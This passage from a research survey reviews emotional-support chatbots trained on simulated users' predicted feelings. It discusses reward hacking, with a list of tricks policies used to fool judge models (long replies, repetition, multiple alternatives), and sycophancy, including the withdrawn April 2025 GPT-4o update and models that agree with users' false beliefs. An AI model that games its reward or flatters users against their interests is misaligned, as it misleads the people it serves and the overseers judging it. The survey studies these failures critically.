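| Before training | 2.34 | 1.81 | 2.40 |
| RLVER | 2.96 | 2.26 | 2.65 |
| NeMo, imitation stage only | 2.76 | 2.07 | 2.62 |
| NeMo | 3.11 | 2.35 | 3.00 |

NeMo beat RLVER on six of the nine measures and was slightly behind on the other three. This is encouraging because the replies had to fit conversations that MindFlow hadn't generated. But more than half of NeMo's overall gain came from the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. The test also can't show how a client would have responded to the replies.

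In a separate comparison of NeMo with RLVER, four college students read pairs of complete conversations from MindFlow, one with each agent. The simulated user had the same profile and background in both. The order was random and the names were hidden. The students chose the better conversation, or a tie, on natural flow, attentiveness, depth of connection and overall quality, and preferred NeMo on most of these. In further comparisons, annotators preferred NeMo's conversations with two other teams' simulators and its replies to PsyDial.

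These comparisons make it less likely that NeMo had only learned to get high scores from MindFlow's scoring prompts. But the annotators did not take part in the conversations, most of which had no real user.

### What people report about themselves

The booking agent LUSTER comes closest to testing whether training on simulated users helps agents do better with people. Crowdworkers who used it said they felt slightly happier than those who used the plain version, but its training also rewarded completed bookings, which could easily explain the difference.

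A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study in which people talked to an emotional support agent trained on predicted emotions or needs and reported how they felt. One may exist, but the main papers on RLVER, NeMo and EmoLLM don't include such a test.

It might not go well. Jaques and colleagues' sentiment-trained bots, for example, drew happier messages but lower ratings. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of chatbots that coach people to exercise. Participants' median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction were higher for the non-empathetic version, which surprised the researchers. This was only a pilot, the researchers later revised the chatbots, and there is no sign that they had trained them on predicted emotions. But it does show that making a chatbot empathetic may not make it more enjoyable.

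A useful first experiment would randomly assign people to talk with NeMo or with the version trained only by imitation, and ask how they feel before and after. Comparing NeMo with an untrained model wouldn't show how much the reward contributed.

### Users who are hard to help

Some people who need support give one-word answers, reject every suggestion or avoid the real problem. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counselors to play such clients. Each counselor talked to three of eight Chinese support systems without knowing which was which, rated them, and gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

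The counselors complained that many systems offered a little empathy and then rushed into advice. They also found some systems too agreeable, siding with the client so strongly that the systems could reinforce a one-sided view. In one conversation, a counselor playing a client disclosed self-harm, and the system apologized for its question and asked about other ways to relax.

Yang and colleagues then built a difficult simulated user from DeepSeek-V3.2. Its prompt makes it less engaged, more resistant, vaguer and less willing to share personal details. They ran 17 systems on 50 challenging cases, once with this user and once with an ordinary one, and a judge model rated every conversation from 1 to 5. The systems didn't include RLVER or NeMo.

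| System | Mood improvement, ordinary user | Mood improvement, difficult user | Empathy, ordinary user | Empathy, difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.88 | 1.52 | 5.00 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.76 | 1.54 | 4.92 | 2.88 |
| GPT-4o | 3.42 | 1.08 | 4.28 | 2.06 |
| SoulChat2.0, a specialized support model | 3.24 | 1.02 | 4.44 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.52 | 1.12 | 3.72 | 2.08 |

Every system's average score on the mood scale fell between 1, meaning that the agent made the user feel worse, and 2, meaning that it brought no relief.

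#### How much of the drop is built in

These mood scores look alarming partly because of how the simulator is built. At each turn, the program has a 30% chance of forcing the user's emotion to get worse, however good the agent's reply was. A ten-turn conversation would contain about three of these setbacks. The prompt also requires the model to attribute them to the agent's latest reply, for instance as a sign that the agent has misunderstood or ignored the user.

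An experiment with SoulChat2.0 shows how much this matters. The researchers switched on one kind of difficulty at a time:

| Difficulty | Mood improvement |
|---|---|
| None | 3.24 |
| Shares little about themselves | 2.92 |
| Terse or vague | 2.06 |
| Low engagement | 1.92 |
| Resistance | 1.90 |
| Unstable emotions, including the forced setbacks | 1.10 |
| All of them | 1.02 |

Unstable emotions alone bring the score almost to the bottom. Resistance and low engagement still lower it a lot, so the simulator does reveal a weakness in how the agent handles uncooperative simulated users. But the table of 17 systems doesn't show how much of each drop is due to the agent.

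The counselors' ratings also suggest that the simulated test is too harsh. They gave the eight systems they tried an average of 2.4 for mood improvement, while the judge gave the same systems an average of 1.0 with the difficult simulated user. For Doubao, a popular Chinese assistant, the ratings were 3.67 and 1.14. The counselors were acting, and only three of them rated each system, so their figures are rough. But the judge's ranking of the systems on mood improvement barely correlated with theirs (0.09). Yang and colleagues attribute this to the judge giving nearly every system the lowest score, which leaves little to rank. The two rankings agreed much better on how human the systems sounded (0.71).

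#### Making difficult users more realistic

Prompting a model to act like a difficult user often doesn't work. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) gave several models profiles that specified traits such as resistance and openness, then checked whether the models' messages displayed them. The prompted models scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on macro F1 for those two traits. The researchers also trained their own simulator on support conversations from Reddit, with separate components that the profile activates to different degrees. It scored above 0.4, which is still far from reliable. Its training data also come from people talking to other people, and they may not treat a chatbot the same way.

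#### Training with difficult users

Yang and colleagues also tried difficult users as a source of training data. GPT-5.4 played the supporter in 1,000 conversations with ordinary simulated users and 1,000 with difficult ones, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to imitate its replies. These are the scores with difficult users:

| Training conversations | Mood improvement | Empathy | Adapting the approach | Safety |
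|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.28 | 3.50 |
| Ordinary users | 1.30 | 2.60 | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Difficult users | 1.26 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Both | 1.42 | 2.80 | 2.62 | 4.00 |

Training with difficult users mainly improved the model's ability to change its approach when a reply didn't work and to respect the user's boundaries. The mixed set gave the best results on most measures, but the paper doesn't report whether it contained more conversations than the other two.

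RLVER's agent, by contrast, did worse after training on demanding users. It had to find good replies by itself, while this model could copy GPT-5.4, so difficult users may be most useful after an agent has learned the basics by imitation. Neither experiment tested the trained agents with real people who were hard to help.

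## How training exploits errors in the user model

A user model can accurately predict how an agent's usual replies make people feel and still be a bad reward. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, and a reply can score highly because it helps the user or because the user model overrates it. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever the user model overrates most. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means that the reward goes up but the thing it was meant to measure does not.

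### Choosing the best-looking reply

The effect appears even without training, in *best-of-n sampling*. The agent writes *n* replies, the user model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

In an invented example, the agent's possible replies to the woman who wants to resign would leave her at an emotion score of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The user model's prediction is the true score plus a random error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 6. If the agent sends whichever of 16 replies has the highest predicted score, that predicted score averages 65.0 but the true score averages only 57.5, so half of the apparent 15-point gain is prediction error.

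Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed scores and errors. When the errors average zero, it is

expected true score = average + (predicted score − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. Here V and E are equal, so half of the gain is real. With errors three times as variable (E = 3V), a quarter would be.

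Random errors waste effort, but the true score still rises as *n* grows. Replies with badly wrong scores do the most damage. Suppose one reply in 100 is a gushing tribute to the user's courage, which the model scores at 95 although its true score is 20.

| Replies to choose from | Random errors only: predicted | Random errors only: true | With the rare flaw: predicted | With the rare flaw: true |
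|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 58.7 | 54.4 | 60.2 | 53.0 |
| 16 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 51.9 |
| 100 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 86.3 | 34.9 |

When the user model has the flaw, the predicted score rises in every row, while the true score peaks early and then falls far below its starting point. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the flaw, because a random sample of 100 replies, the same as the number of moments in SAGE's comparison with human annotators, has a 37% chance of containing no gushing tribute.

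Reinforcement learning also makes the rare reply more common. At first, about 4% of GRPO groups of four contain a tribute. When one does and the other three replies get similar scores, the tribute's advantage is close to +1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. The next round therefore contains more tributes, and the process repeats.

### The curves from 2022 and later work

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized replies against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

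They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original one by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = *d* · (α − β · *d*)

PPO: gain = *d* · (α − β · log *d*)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly exploitation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and falls to zero when *d* reaches 5. The best-of-n formula, fitted on up to 1,000 replies per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

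Larger reward models had a lower β, so training against them could continue longer before the quality of replies fell. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. They didn't think the models of 2022 could manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

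Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

In its simplest form, the formula implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 41%, and that the distance a policy should move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow.

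Both teams used a gold model instead of people. Gao and colleagues point out that any gap between raters' labels and what people really want would add to the losses they measured. The data law also doesn't transfer directly to SAGE, whose simulator follows a prompt and didn't learn from a set of comparisons.

### Is an emotion score verifiable?

Wang and colleagues present RLVER as a way around reward hacking. Their argument has three premises:

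1. The simulated user's score comes from stated reasoning about the user's persona, goals and conversation.
2. A score derived this way is verifiable.
3. A verifiable score resists hacking, because it avoids the opacity of learned reward functions.

The simulator writes out its reasons before it gives a number, but those reasons may not explain the number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that write a critique of two replies and then pick the better one. Even when a model picked the right reply, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematics, right answers rarely came with bad reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to how easily a model can guess right when there are only two options. SAGE's simulator has more than two options, but it could still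 get the direction right for the wrong reasons.

Wang and colleagues also call the score deterministic. If they mean that the same conversation always gets the same score, that score can still be wrong. When the errors consistently favor certain replies, training reinforces them instead of averaging them out.

The second premise uses "verifiable" loosely, because there is no fact about an invented user to check the score against. A reader of SAGE's reasoning could object that the woman wouldn't feel better after that reply, but no evidence could show whether the objection was right. People are also unlikely to read much of the reasoning during training, since 350 PPO steps at RLVER's batch size of 32 use roughly 11,000 conversations.

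The third premise is doubtful even where the facts are clear. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that language models prompted to judge mathematics are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, so their wording may not have looked suspicious. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) argues that training on verifiable rewards can itself lead to reward hacking.

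If scores rise suspiciously fast, developers can sample the simulator's written reasoning and look for a pattern, which they couldn't do with a score alone. This helps them investigate hacking, though it doesn't make the score hard to hack.

### What RLVER's agents learned

Wang and colleagues tested for one common exploit, writing longer and longer replies, by tracking the number of tokens on 30 test scenarios during training. At first, the PPO model with thinking wrote less than the version without thinking, and its output grew only after its emotion scores were already high. The GRPO model with thinking also wrote less than its counterpart for most of training. They conclude that longer replies don't explain the higher scores.

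That seems right, but it is weak evidence about whether the emotion score itself favors length. The training objective included extra terms meant partly to control verbosity, and these may have kept replies short regardless of how the simulator scored long ones.

A policy can also exploit a simulator with short replies. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without a thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "You're not alone", yet still scored far higher than the untrained model. If stock phrases can earn such high scores, the policy has limited reason to find out what a particular user needs.

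#### An adversarial test

In May 2026, S K and colleagues tested RLVER's agents on users who gaslight them, escalate, or demand unconditional validation. Their benchmark has six kinds of adversarial conversation and penalizes formulaic replies. They ran 480 dialogues, divided among two RLVER models and two untrained ones, each with and without thinking.

The PPO model with thinking achieved a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its dialogues collapsed, and it detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often. But it was not significantly better than the untrained model at tracking the user's emotional state (p = 0.650), which was measured separately from how much each model improved that state.

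We would expect this if training mostly taught the model which replies raise the score, and less about reading the user. But the better detection of hidden intentions points the other way. A non-significant result also doesn't show no improvement, particularly with about 60 dialogues per version. S K and colleagues interpret the gap as a fact about behavior with this family of simulators, not as evidence about what the model understands or whether it is ready for clinical use.

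The high baseline is odd because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 13.3 out of 100 in RLVER's own test, which used supposedly cooperative users. If the two scores are comparable, the adversarial users were much easier to satisfy than the cooperative ones.

Annotators in Wei and colleagues' replication rated the trained model higher, which is some evidence that it also made real improvements. The policy probably learned some better habits and some that only suit the simulator, but the emotion score doesn't show which are which.

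### More accurate models that were easier to exploit

In *Echo-N1* (December 2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared several reward models while training a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters. One was WorldPM, a scalar model, which turns a reply directly into a number. Another was a generative model, which wrote out its reasoning about what the user wanted, then decided whether the reply was better than a reference reply. Both learned about empathy from the same preference data.

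The team also trained two models to judge whether a reply sounded human, one that received only the reply and one that also received the conversation. The harder test in the table gave the empathy models replies from an unfamiliar model, and gave the two judges replies that had fooled earlier judges.

| Reward model | Ordinary test | Harder test | When used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies soon hit the length limit |
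| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily |
| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Replies sounded natural but lost their logic |
| Human-likeness, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

In both pairs, the policy exploited the model that had done better on both tests, so choosing a reward model by test accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one each time. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generative empathy model, which got credit only if it chose correctly with the two replies in both orders.

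The scalar model had learned to give long replies higher scores. The better replies in its training data were usually longer, and when the team checked by hand, longer replies often were better. Length was therefore a good indicator of quality in ordinary replies. Once the policy could choose the length, it raised its score by adding words, and length no longer indicated quality. The human-likeness judge had a simpler flaw. It did not see the conversation, so it could not penalize a natural sentence that made no sense as an answer.

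The experiment doesn't prove that written reasoning made the generative model robust, because that model's training run also included a human-likeness reward, a reference reply and a yes-or-no score. Adding a reference reply to the scalar model delayed hacking from about 3,000 samples to about 4,000. A yes-or-no score also delayed it. Neither stopped it, so the generative model itself probably contributed to the robustness.

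The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which generative reward models that reason before answering did better on validation tests than those that only answer. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy was trained against the models.

A generative reward model can also learn shortcuts during its own training. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded their model only for reaching the right verdict, its reward soon levelled off and its performance on held-out data got worse. The model kept improving when they also rewarded sound reasoning steps.

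### Tricks that work on judge models

Before training their own judges of human-likeness, Zhang and colleagues tried prompting leading models to judge it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model correctly distinguished human messages from machine-written ones 42 to 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the team used a prompted judge as the reward, the score kept rising while the chatbot's messages grew stranger.

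*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a policy exploits a judge's errors. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do a user simulator's job, predicting what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The judge, a copy of the same starting model, compared each prediction with what the person had really said and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the information.

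The judge's score rose throughout training. The researchers also tracked the log-probability the model assigned to people's real replies, where values closer to zero mean better predictions. Two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones.

| Training | Judge's score (out of 2) | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
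| Judge, no thinking | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Thinking, rewarded for predicting real replies | – | −1.24 | 49.8% |

The model with the highest judge score was the worst at predicting people. Thinking before replying amplified whatever the reward encouraged. It made reward hacking worse when the reward came from the judge, and improved predictions when the reward was the probability of the real reply. We therefore can't infer from RLVER's gains from thinking whether its reward was sound.

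The researchers list the tricks they found:

- very long replies
- needless confirmation of details from the conversation
- unnecessary clarifying questions
- several alternative replies, with the extras in parentheses
- word-for-word repetition of recent messages

Most of these tricks make some sense given the criteria. For instance, offering several alternatives gives the reply more chances to match what the person said. Filtering and a reward for appropriate length stopped some of the simpler ones, but new tricks appeared.

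The policy learned to exploit this judge's errors even though the judge had advantages that an emotion reward usually lacks. It could compare each reply with a real person's answer, and the team had kept only criteria on which judges' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5. They had dropped two other criteria because even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.35.

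Some of the same habits could pass for empathy. An agent that restates everything the woman said, agrees warmly and asks another question may seem attentive in a single reply, but she might well find it exhausting over ten turns.

### What the remedies can do

The Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier is a common safeguard. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that other settings might give a different result.

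To know when to stop training, developers need a measurement that the policy isn't training on, because the emotion score keeps rising past the peak. Ideally, they would collect reports from real users at several points during training, which could also be used to retrain the user model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of PPO training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · *d* · log *k* to the gold score. Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar replies but not from random errors.

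Wang and colleagues rely partly on a wide range of simulated users, which they argue makes it harder to exploit any one user's preferences. This should help against replies that please only one type of person, but it doesn't help much against replies that exploit quirks of DeepSeek-V3, which plays all of the users.

Using several different models as simulators would help more. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four user models with independent errors would raise the true score from 57.5 to 59.5. If only one of the four overrated the gushing tribute and the rest correctly scored it at 20, its score would average about 39 instead of 95, and the agent would almost never choose it. Averaging would not help if all four overrated it.

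Separate judges offer similar protection. Zhang and colleagues criticize SAGE for not separating the simulated user from the scorer. Their own test environment withholds the scoring criteria from the model playing the user. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues train a policy against one judge and evaluate it with three from other model families. If the training judge's score rises and the other three judges' scores don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

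A stronger judge may be harder to fool. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. However, they didn't train a model against it because of the cost, so they didn't test whether training would exploit weaknesses specific to that judge.

Reference replies and yes-or-no rewards limit how much a policy can gain from an inflated score. If the reference reply scores 60, a good reply that scores 61 and a gushing tribute that scores 95 both earn a reward of 1, so the policy no longer gains by pushing the score from 61 to 95. But training will still favor gushing replies if they beat the reference more reliably than honest ones do. That may be why these measures delayed reward hacking in *Echo-N1* without preventing it.

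Mahmoud and colleagues also look for rubrics that leave out something important, a problem that better judges can't solve. A reply to the woman could meet every criterion for warmth and validation, and every judge could score it correctly, even though no criterion covered whether she should send the email tonight.

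## Users who feel better without being better off

Suppose the user model correctly predicts that applauding the woman's resignation raises her emotion score to 70, while mentioning the bonus raises it to only 55. Other simulators give the same result, and she confirms it when asked. Training will still teach the agent to applaud, and the remedies for reward hacking don't help because there is no error to correct.

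### The case for rewarding relief

A developer could defend the reward like this:

1. Emotional support aims to relieve distress.
2. Relief from distress benefits the person.
3. So if a model predicts relief accurately, its prediction is a fair thing to reward.

The argument has some force. Distress is unpleasant in itself, and someone who lies awake over a harmless mistake would be better off sleeping. A chatbot also can't fix most of what upsets people.

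The first premise leaves out that the woman presumably wants to make a good decision as well as feel better. RLVER allows for this, since about half of its simulated users want analysis, advice or help with self-reflection. But the reward is the emotion score, so good analysis is rewarded only if it makes the simulated user feel better.

The second premise is true if nothing else changes. If applause gives her a pleasant evening but makes her lose the bonus, the relief is real but probably not worth losing the bonus for.

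False comfort is a harder case. Suppose a man asks whether his late wife was in pain at the end. The agent has hospital notes showing that she was, but tells him she wasn't. He feels better, and nothing he does later depends on the answer. On the view that welfare is only a matter of how life feels, the lie helped him. Many people would disagree, because he wanted to know what happened. The harm would be clearer if he had asked about a lump on his own neck, since false reassurance could keep him away from a doctor.

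Some bad feelings are also appropriate. A driver who feels guilty about scraping a parked car and leaving may call the owner because of that guilt. If an agent talks him out of feeling guilty, he loses his reason to act. A daughter whose father died two weeks ago has nothing to put right, but she may want company without wanting to stop feeling sad. SAGE can partly handle this because its emotion score includes engagement in the conversation, so a grieving user who feels understood could score well. A score based only on mood would count her remaining sadness as a failure.

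Even if relief usually helps, the conclusion depends on the stronger claim that the replies that relieve people most also help them most. This has to hold for the replies that training discovers, not just for ordinary ones. In *Echo-N1*, length was a good sign of quality until the policy could choose the length. Relief could similarly stop being a good sign of benefit, even if all the user model's predictions were correct.

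### Feeling, endorsement and welfare

It helps to separate how a person feels right after a reply, whether she would still endorse the reply later, and whether she is better off because of it. These are invented cases:

| Reply | Right after | A month later | Better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applauds the resignation | Feels much better | Probably regrets it | Probably not |
| Mentions the bonus | Feels a little better | Probably glad of it | Probably |
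| Lies to the widower | Feels better | Glad, unless he finds out | Disputed |
| Tells the driver to call the owner | Feels worse | Probably glad of it | Probably |

An emotion score measures only the first of these. Later endorsement is usually a better guide to welfare, but it can also be wrong. The woman might still be glad she resigned if nobody ever told her about the bonus.

### What RLVER's agents learned to do

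Wang and colleagues tracked how often RLVER's agents used each support strategy during training. In the PPO model with thinking, the frequency of "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53, and praise also rose markedly. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every run. (They describe these figures as proportions of turns, but the unit isn't clear.)

They also had a language model rate each version on a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy). The untrained model scored near −3.33, and PPO with thinking reached +4.08. Because solutions and empathy are at opposite ends, the scale can't measure improvement in both.

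Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy". In their view, advice and problem analysis were low-effort shortcuts that the reward kept the agent from exploiting. Some evidence supports this. The PPO model with thinking timed its advice better, and a judge model rated every trained version above the original on all five abilities it assessed, including practical solutions. Only 123 of the 500 training users mainly want praise or agreement that they aren't at fault, so flattery alone shouldn't satisfy the rest.

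The rival reading is that the agent drifted towards sycophancy, meaning that it agrees with or praises users more than the facts or their interests warrant. The details of the setup make this plausible:

- The "deep empathy" category includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view. It also includes stories from the supporter's own life, which a language model has to make up.
- The training prompt tells the agent to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them. It doesn't mention whether the friend is right.
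- Sixty-six training users believe they did nothing wrong and want the agent to agree. That hidden intention specifies what the user believes, not whether it is true.

The conversation about the poorly received idea fits either reading. The user reports that their boss said the idea "lacked depth". The agent is kind, offers to help the user prepare to talk with the boss, and mentions taking time to rethink the approach. But it never asks what the idea was, and it tells the user that speaking up "is leadership, whether people recognize it right away or not".

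Researchers could separate the two readings with a fairly simple experiment that runs that conversation twice, with the same hurt feelings but different facts. In one version the user prepared the idea carefully, and in the other the user never checked the budget. An empathetic agent would be equally kind in both but would judge the idea differently, while a sycophantic one would praise it both times. Counting strategies can't reveal this difference, because the counts include praise whether or not it was deserved.

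*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) presents a test of this kind. A simulated user pressures the agent over five messages, and a judge model gives the whole conversation two scores. The first measures sycophancy, including whether the agent gives in without new evidence and whether its praise is proportionate. The second measures whether the agent acknowledges the user's feelings without exaggerating them or taking over the user's decisions. An agent can pass one and fail the other. In one example, a team lead is frustrated about a colleague's missed deadline and wants to complain. An agent that calls the complaint proof of exceptional leadership fails on proportionate praise, and RLVER's line about leadership would probably fail for the same reason.

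*FIGS* tested eight widely used models, which tended to give in under pressure or to respond coldly when instructed to put accuracy first. Running RLVER's agents through *FIGS* before and after training would be a good test of the competing interpretations, although *FIGS* uses language models as both the user and the judge.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this failure involved real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It could have encouraged a user who wanted to send an angry resignation email, for example, even if sending it would have harmed them.

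OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Giving the thumbs-based signal more weight can change which reply wins, even if both signals score the replies as before. Suppose the primary signal gives the applauding reply 50 and the cautioning reply 80, while the thumbs-based signal gives them 90 and 40 (invented numbers). If the thumbs count for a fifth of the total, the cautioning reply wins by 72 to 58. If they count for half, the applauding reply wins by 70 to 60.

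The checks before launch had the same weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is strong evidence that users can like a model that its own developer considers bad for them, but weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the change the signal caused.

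Zhang and colleagues did not test the withdrawn GPT-4o update with SAGE. The version that tops their ranking, with a score of 79.9, is from March 26, 2025, a month before that update. RLVER's best agent nearly matched this score. The August 2024 version scored only 31.8, and the ranking can't show how much of the rise came from better support and how much from agreeableness. Testing the withdrawn version would have been informative, because a higher score would have been a serious problem for SAGE.

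### Does warmth make models less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style alone makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer. They told it to use the tone of a closest friend and leave every fact unchanged (the prompt is in their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies.

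The original models got 4 to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models made more errors on all four, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 percentage points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9). What the user added to the question also mattered:

| The user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
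|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the belief, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with it.

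The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b on one test. So a model that is able to produce the right answer can still abandon it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Four personas scored similarly on neutral questions, but after users had pushed back over several turns, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

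Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the warm models' extra errors. They admit that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

#### The dispute

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment lacked the most important control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three small models on the original replies and on warm versions. On the three tests that use the earlier study's question sets (trivia, misconceptions and medicine), average accuracy across the models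 fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so on these figures the warm tone did not itself reduce accuracy.

That objection is serious, but if unsuitable training data were the whole problem, the cold models should have got worse too, and they mostly didn't. Model size may partly explain the difference. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the cold models were Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

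The sycophancy test also had little room to detect harm, because the untrained Llama model already gave in to the user almost every time. It resisted agreeing in only 3.7% of 900 cases, and the warm model resisted in 3.6%.

A second experiment used training data that matched the tests better. GPT-4o wrote the replies either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone that suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. One test measured honesty, roughly whether a model under pressure sticks to what it otherwise says it believes:

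| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Constant warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But the test has only 125 questions, this experiment had no neutral version, and in the first experiment the warm models were more honest than the neutral ones. The most defensible conclusion is that fine-tuning can damage small models with or without warmth, and that constant warmth probably adds a risk when a user is wrong.

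Both teams mostly trained models to imitate warm text, so neither result transfers directly to training on an emotion reward. Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward centered on empathy, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model RLVER used. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell and resistance to sycophancy fell slightly. This is the closest test of the question here, but it was a single training run, and the reward was based on empathy in the replies, not a simulated user's feelings.

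### What else to reward

#### Accuracy

An obvious solution is to reward accuracy as well as emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but call it an open question whether a model can keep both properties. Shi and colleagues leave it to future work. The best sign that it can work is *EmoLLM*, whose reward includes a term for reliability. Its accuracy rose in all four domains, but nobody tested it without that term.

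Rewarding accuracy wouldn't fix the resignation example, though. "You deserve better than this, and I'm proud of you" contains no factual error, but it leaves out the bonus. The reward would also have to penalize omitting information that matters to the decision. Someone would then have to define what matters, which is much harder than checking a trivia answer.

#### Cognitive growth

NeMo also rewards improvements in the user's understanding and plans, as well as her relief. This gives the agent a reason to mention the bonus, but the same simulator scores both aims. If the simulated woman becomes convinced that resigning tonight is a brave and well-considered plan, her cognitive score could rise along with her mood. The second aim protects her only if the simulator can tell a good plan from one she merely feels good about.

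#### Delayed ratings

Developers could also ask users for feedback later. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither of its two posts on the withdrawal reports how well this worked.

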